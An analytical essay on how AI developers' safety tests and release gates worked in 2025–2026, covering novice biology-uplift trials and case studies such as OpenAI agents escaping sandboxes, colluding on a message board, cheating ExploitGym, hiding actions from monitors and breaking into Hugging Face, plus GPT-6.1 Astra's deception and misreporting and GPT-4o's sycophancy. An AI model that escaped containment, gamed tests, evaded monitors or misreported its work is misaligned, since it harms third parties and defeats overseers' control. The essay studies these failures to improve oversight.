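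High scores on biology questions may not mean that a model can help someone do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

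Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

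Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less confident that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

This trial is the best evidence available on how AI affects novices' lab work, but it is a weak basis for reassurance. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a developer had used it as an evaluation gate for an effect of that size, with a 10% prior probability of danger and a 5% false-alarm rate. The negative result would have lowered the probability of danger only to about 7%.

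The models tested are also out of date. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6, but participants had used none of its models newer than Opus 4.1. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors writes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. Waiting for such a trial would delay a release by most of a year, so developers will usually base their decisions on quicker, less realistic tests.

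Quicker tests can produce very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Many of the same models were used in the laboratory trial. The study was smaller than that trial, with 57 participants, only 10 of whom did all the written and multiple-choice problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

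The gap between the two results suggests that a gate based on computer tasks would raise false alarms about novices at the bench, which is the safer kind of error. Fewer of those alarms might be false if machines took over the manual work. *ABC-Bench* describes a laboratory check in which OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot.

### Scoring and reporting biological and chemical tests

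Two testers can give the same model very different scores if they treat refusals differently. *ABC-Bench* leaves refused questions out of its results on individual tasks, while Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero on one of their benchmarks. If a model refuses 50 questions out of 100 and answers 40 of the other 50 correctly, it scores 80% by the first method and 40% by the second. The 80% is more relevant to what the model could do for somebody who gets around its refusals, and the 40% to what it does for an ordinary user. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which method was used.

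The choice of grader also affects the results. Nayan and colleagues found the 21 significant effects mentioned above when a language model judged whether answers complied with harmful requests, but only one when they searched the same answers for keywords. A developer who used the cheaper keyword search would have concluded that the wording of a test hardly matters, which would be wrong if the language model judged correctly.

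Reporting standards should make such choices visible. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), no single model report satisfied STREAM's criteria. A better report would let outsiders judge how sensitive a test is likely to be, though it would not make the test more sensitive.

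Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a candid and informative account of a weak test. Before releasing Beam, Reflection asked a small group of novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a competitor's model. The plans written with Beam's help scored lower. Reflection states that the difference was not statistically significant, that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and that it used the trial as one input in assessing the added risk of release.

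The comparison also can't show that a model is safe unless Kimi K3 is safe. Suppose each new model gives novices 5% more help than the one before, and no trial is large enough to detect a 5% difference. After ten releases, all of which passed, novices would get 63% more help than at the start.

### Caution when a test can't rule the danger out

An insensitive or saturated test does less damage if the developer treats doubt as a reason for safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection. If the laboratory trial is a good guide, some of these alarms may have been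 false, and the companies paid for extra safeguards as a precaution.

Developers have also found specific dangers through testing. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a study before release in which 527 people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model's help. Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped to write. The model improved plans enough to cross Amazon's threshold in one of the four areas, radiological weapons. Amazon acted on this result by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating its content moderation, and in repeat tests the model fell below the threshold.

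The study measured expert opinion of the plans, since nobody carried them out. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant and reached at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. This demanding threshold protects against false alarms but makes misses more likely. If one user in 20 went from no chance of success to certain success and nobody else improved, the average would rise by only five percentage points. That would count as no material help, even though for mass-casualty weapons that one user may be the one who matters. The choice of measure also made a large difference. On a looser measure, whether the model gave expert-level instruction, the model met the threshold in all four areas.

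The retest deserves less weight than the original test because Amazon had trained the model on the problem it found, and a model can learn to pass a particular test without becoming equally safe elsewhere. Engineers who repaired the pump's overdose fault and reran the same bench test would similarly be unsure about faults the bench can't reproduce.

Caution also seems to depend on how much it requires of a company. After finding it hard to judge whether its models could automate research, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, as if they might have reached its threshold for that ability. The only other requirement for crossing that threshold was a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic did not treat doubt the same way for its higher threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.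 It wrote that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like, but it judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold and released it under the existing safeguards. It had some evidence for this judgment, since experts who used the model in a trial still produced protocols with critical errors that would not have worked.

If a developer always applies the safeguards, protection depends on how well they work, not on the test's sensitivity. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. They were answering benchmark questions, many of which a safeguard might reasonably allow, so the figure is not a failure rate for the protections against weapons. It still suggests that the safeguards themselves need testing.

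### From a test result to harm

These experiments measured scores, refusals, laboratory skills and expert opinions of plans. None measured whether a gate reduces harm, and how closely any of these results relates to an attack is largely a matter of judgement.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This link between a trial result and real-world risk is an informed guess, and forecasters had not done well at predicting the trial itself. According to Hong and colleagues, they had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence.

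Such outbreaks, like other catastrophes, are too rare to show whether a gate prevents them, but the gate's sensitivity is easier to study. A developer could ask one team to train some models to have a harmless hidden ability, much as Montoya and colleagues trained models to have a harmless habit, and mix them with ordinary models. A second team, not knowing which models had been altered, would run the usual tests on all of them. The share of altered models it caught would estimate the gate's sensitivity, though the estimate would probably be too high if planted abilities are easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

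## Incidents and release decisions, 2025 and 2026

Incidents and contested launches show how a whole safety procedure works in a real release, where all the steps run together under a deadline and the people who weigh the results work for the company that wants to launch. They are messier evidence than experiments, which can isolate one step. Each case raises three questions: whether a rule covered the danger, whether people followed the rule, and whether following it changed what happened.

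### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

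According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had gone through the normal review. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and the users who got it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and decided to launch the update.

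The A/B test was probably worse than useless for detecting sycophancy. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the update became sycophantic partly because the company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also largely measured whether users liked the answers. If one update in ten is sycophantic, and 95% of sycophantic updates pass such a test compared with 80% of the others, then an update that passes has about a 12% chance of being sycophantic, up from 10% before the test.

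Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the process.

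OpenAI followed its release process, but the process missed the problem, so by that standard the case is means-ends decoupling. The company also had a policy in its Model Spec that it did not put into practice.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to the process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. That policy would have stopped this update. It might also stop many harmless ones, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

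### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, each using software tools to work through a task independently. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access. The agents got out of the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

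Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

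The agents were trying to cheat on the test, ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a main reason was to look up solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had already found a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would have done little to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's plan to reward models for recognizing a broken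 task and stopping makes sense under either account.

A rule covered the agents' isolation, and OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. If staff set up the sandbox as intended, this part of the incident is an example of means-ends decoupling.

By contrast, no rule seems to have required monitoring here. OpenAI already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. The company also left out the safeguards that customers' versions have so that it could measure the models' full abilities, which made the test more dangerous. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

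OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so it was testing them on a fault it already knew about. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

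### Alarms before the attack

Staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
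| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the evaluation and, a day later, linked it to Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. In Rae and Alexander's terms, it was revealing but not acted on. It is unclear whether anybody broke a rule, because OpenAI does not report whether its incident response plan required staff to stop a run in such a case. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old ones were vague. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

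The response on 5 July was much more vigorous, but it still failed. Staff closed the routes they had found, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw, all of which is ordinary good practice after a break-in. But closing individual routes did not address the agents' reason for looking for a way out, much as repairing the shuttle's tiles had not stopped the foam from falling. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, the agents had found another route.

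OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alerts now go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new rule requires someone to prove that the run is safe to continue, whereas engineers at NASA had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. If the rule had applied on 27 June, and that day's alert had counted as serious enough, the run should have stopped.

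OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, and under the rule, every false alarm that takes more than half an hour to resolve will interrupt somebody's work. People start to skip or narrow a rule when following it becomes expensive and disruptive.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it set the dates that METR could investigate. The company's response and planned remedies were out of scope, so METR's report can't show whether staff followed the rules. METR admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

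### When the test causes the harm

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The word "misconfigured" suggests that staff did not set up the tests as intended. That would be closer to policy-practice decoupling than OpenAI's case, but only if Anthropic had a rule on how to isolate such tests or a requirement to check their settings. The disclosure doesn't establish whether it had either.

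In both companies' cases, the safety test was itself the source of the harm. The formula *c* × *e* leaves this possibility out, because it assumes that a procedure at worst does nothing. Let *H* be the harm that would occur without the procedure, and *k* the harm that the procedure causes if people always carry it out. Then

net harm prevented = *c* × (*e* × *H* − *k*)

Suppose a test could prevent 10 of 100 injuries but causes 15. Full compliance leads to five more injuries than no test, and half compliance leads to 2.5 more, so enforcing the rule increases injuries.

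A pump on a test bench can't hurt anyone, so *k* is zero for the pump maker. For tests of hacking ability, *k* depends on how well the sandbox contains the model, and it will tend to rise as models get better at breaking out. A test that was safe one year can therefore become dangerous in a later year, even if the company runs it the same way. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic should have skipped the tests, because a developer that never measures hacking ability may release a dangerous model without knowing it, which could do far more harm than these breaches did.

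### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's evaluation gate succeeded more clearly with the company's next major model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of cyber concerns.

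After more tests, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). One benchmark was no longer useful because Astra scored 100% and might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI replaced it with 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The release began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers received the most powerful cyber functions.

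If the standing procedure produced these decisions, it should work again next time, but if OpenAI was reacting to the break-in, the effect of the break-in may fade.

The restriction on cyber functions seems to have resulted mostly from the procedure. The company had defined the threshold in advance, the tests that triggered the restriction were run on Astra, and Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The framework already required safeguards for a Critical model, both during development and before release.

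The training pause looks more like a reaction. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons, but it also says it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework, which suggests that the framework had not already called for the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as something the company had always said it would do, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But a general intention of this kind is not quite a rule, because nobody can check when it applies.

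The two causes are also hard to separate because thresholds need interpretation. In February, OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous safeguard requirement in a way that let it release GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed protections. In August, it treated uncertainty as a reason to slow down. The evidence about Astra was stronger, but OpenAI's agents had also just broken into another company, which gave it good reason to be cautious when in doubt.

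It is less clear how much the safeguards reduce the danger. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once with Astra and a more than 99% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals would therefore not be enough on their own, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch misuse that the model doesn't refuse.

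The company also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks as a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra solved some of the tasks legitimately, which is a reason not to drop every task that earlier models failed. OpenAI does not say how many tests it ran, and evaluation awareness could have made Astra behave better than it would elsewhere.

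### The September pause

About two and a half weeks after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and resumed training without internet access on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

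An incident led to this pause, not a gate. It happened after OpenAI had tightened the isolation of its research systems in August, and the tighter isolation had failed in at least one place. However, there is no report that this model broke into another company, and OpenAI stopped training much sooner after the warning than it had in the summer.

During the pause, OpenAI tested its sandboxes directly by setting teams of agents to try to break out of them. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had used. This is good evidence that the exercise found real problems and led to changes. The company added that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from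 its monitors, which leaves open whether there were routes that were harder to exploit.

The number of flaws found doesn't show how many remain, but a second, independent search would help estimate that. If one team found ten flaws and another found eight, with two on both lists, the second team would have found a fifth of the flaws the first team found. This suggests that its eight are also about a fifth of the total, which would mean 40 flaws, with 24 still unknown. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

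METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate review earlier in 2026 and published findings on 22 October. According to The Straits Times, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

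On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

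The model had improved in other ways. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain mentions less "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI had named the refusal to give up as one of the causes of the break-in at Hugging Face, so the same change could make a model both more useful and more dangerous. The case also shows that one model's good result is weak evidence about the next model. GPT-6 Astra had done very well in OpenAI's tests of staying within its authorized scope, but its successor fell short on the same quality within weeks.

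The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test changing a decision, since OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch. It is less clear which rule led to the decision. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch, and that promise would have required shelving the model. But the company had also raised its alignment standards after the July incident. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. Outsiders had criticized the company's testing at that stage.

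External pressure could also have mattered. OpenAI had just disclosed further incidents, it had stopped training its best models, and Altman had joined calls for slower AI development. Releasing a model known to be more deceptive than the last one would have been embarrassing that week. A release blocked without such pressure would be better evidence that the gate works on its own.

As far as these accounts show, OpenAI has not published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed, so an outsider can't check whether the company applied the same standard to GPT-6 Astra.

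### Embedded evaluators and safety cases

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the developers. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access", as announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team will publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, for instance to protect customers' data. OpenAI had given its investigators much less freedom in August.

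OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement does not provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in late September. If he is right on both counts, OpenAI is meeting the easier commitment but not Altman's harder one, and only people who remember Altman's promise will notice.

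Formal access is also of little use if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The report also raises the unsettled question of who will pay for the evaluators' work.

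An evaluator could use this access merely to confirm that a company follows its procedures. According to The Decoder, however, METR called for independent investigations of root causes after the Hugging Face incident, including whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address them. That last question concerns *e*, and OpenAI had kept it outside the August investigation.

In September 2026, OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training runs. This would move the review to before a dangerous model exists. It would also use a method that the Nimrod inquiry found seriously deficient in practice. Its effectiveness will depend largely on whether the people who write the case are free to conclude that the run should not go ahead.

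### A few cases, mostly from one company

OpenAI wrote the main account of nearly every case here and decides what to disclose. By late October it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, so outsiders can study only a small share of the incidents in detail. The attack on Hugging Face became public because Hugging Face noticed it and announced it five days before OpenAI did. A developer that monitors less will also find less, so the lack of comparable cases from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI doesn't show that their tests are safer.

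Nobody can know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in October, or whether an unrestricted GPT-6 Astra would have helped anyone carry out a serious attack, because prevented harm can't be observed. For the decisions in the table, "affected the outcome" therefore means only that the company did something different. We can't tell whether that made anyone safer.

| Case | Did a rule cover the danger? | Did people follow it? | Did following it affect the outcome? |
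|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes in the Model Spec, but no release test measured it | They followed the release process | No, the update went out |
| Hugging Face: isolating the agents | Yes | Apparently | Not enough, since the agents escaped |
| Hugging Face: monitoring their reasoning | No rule for these evaluations | – | – |
| Hugging Face: the June alert | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | The run continued |
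| Anthropic's three breaches | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | Yes, the Critical threshold | Apparently | Yes, OpenAI delayed the model and limited access |
| Training pause after the July incident | Only in part | Apparently, where a rule applied | The pause changed the schedule, but mainly because of the incident |
| September training pause | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | An incident prompted the pause, and OpenAI used it to repair flaws |
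| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, though OpenAI's exact standard is not public | Apparently | Yes, OpenAI cancelled the release |
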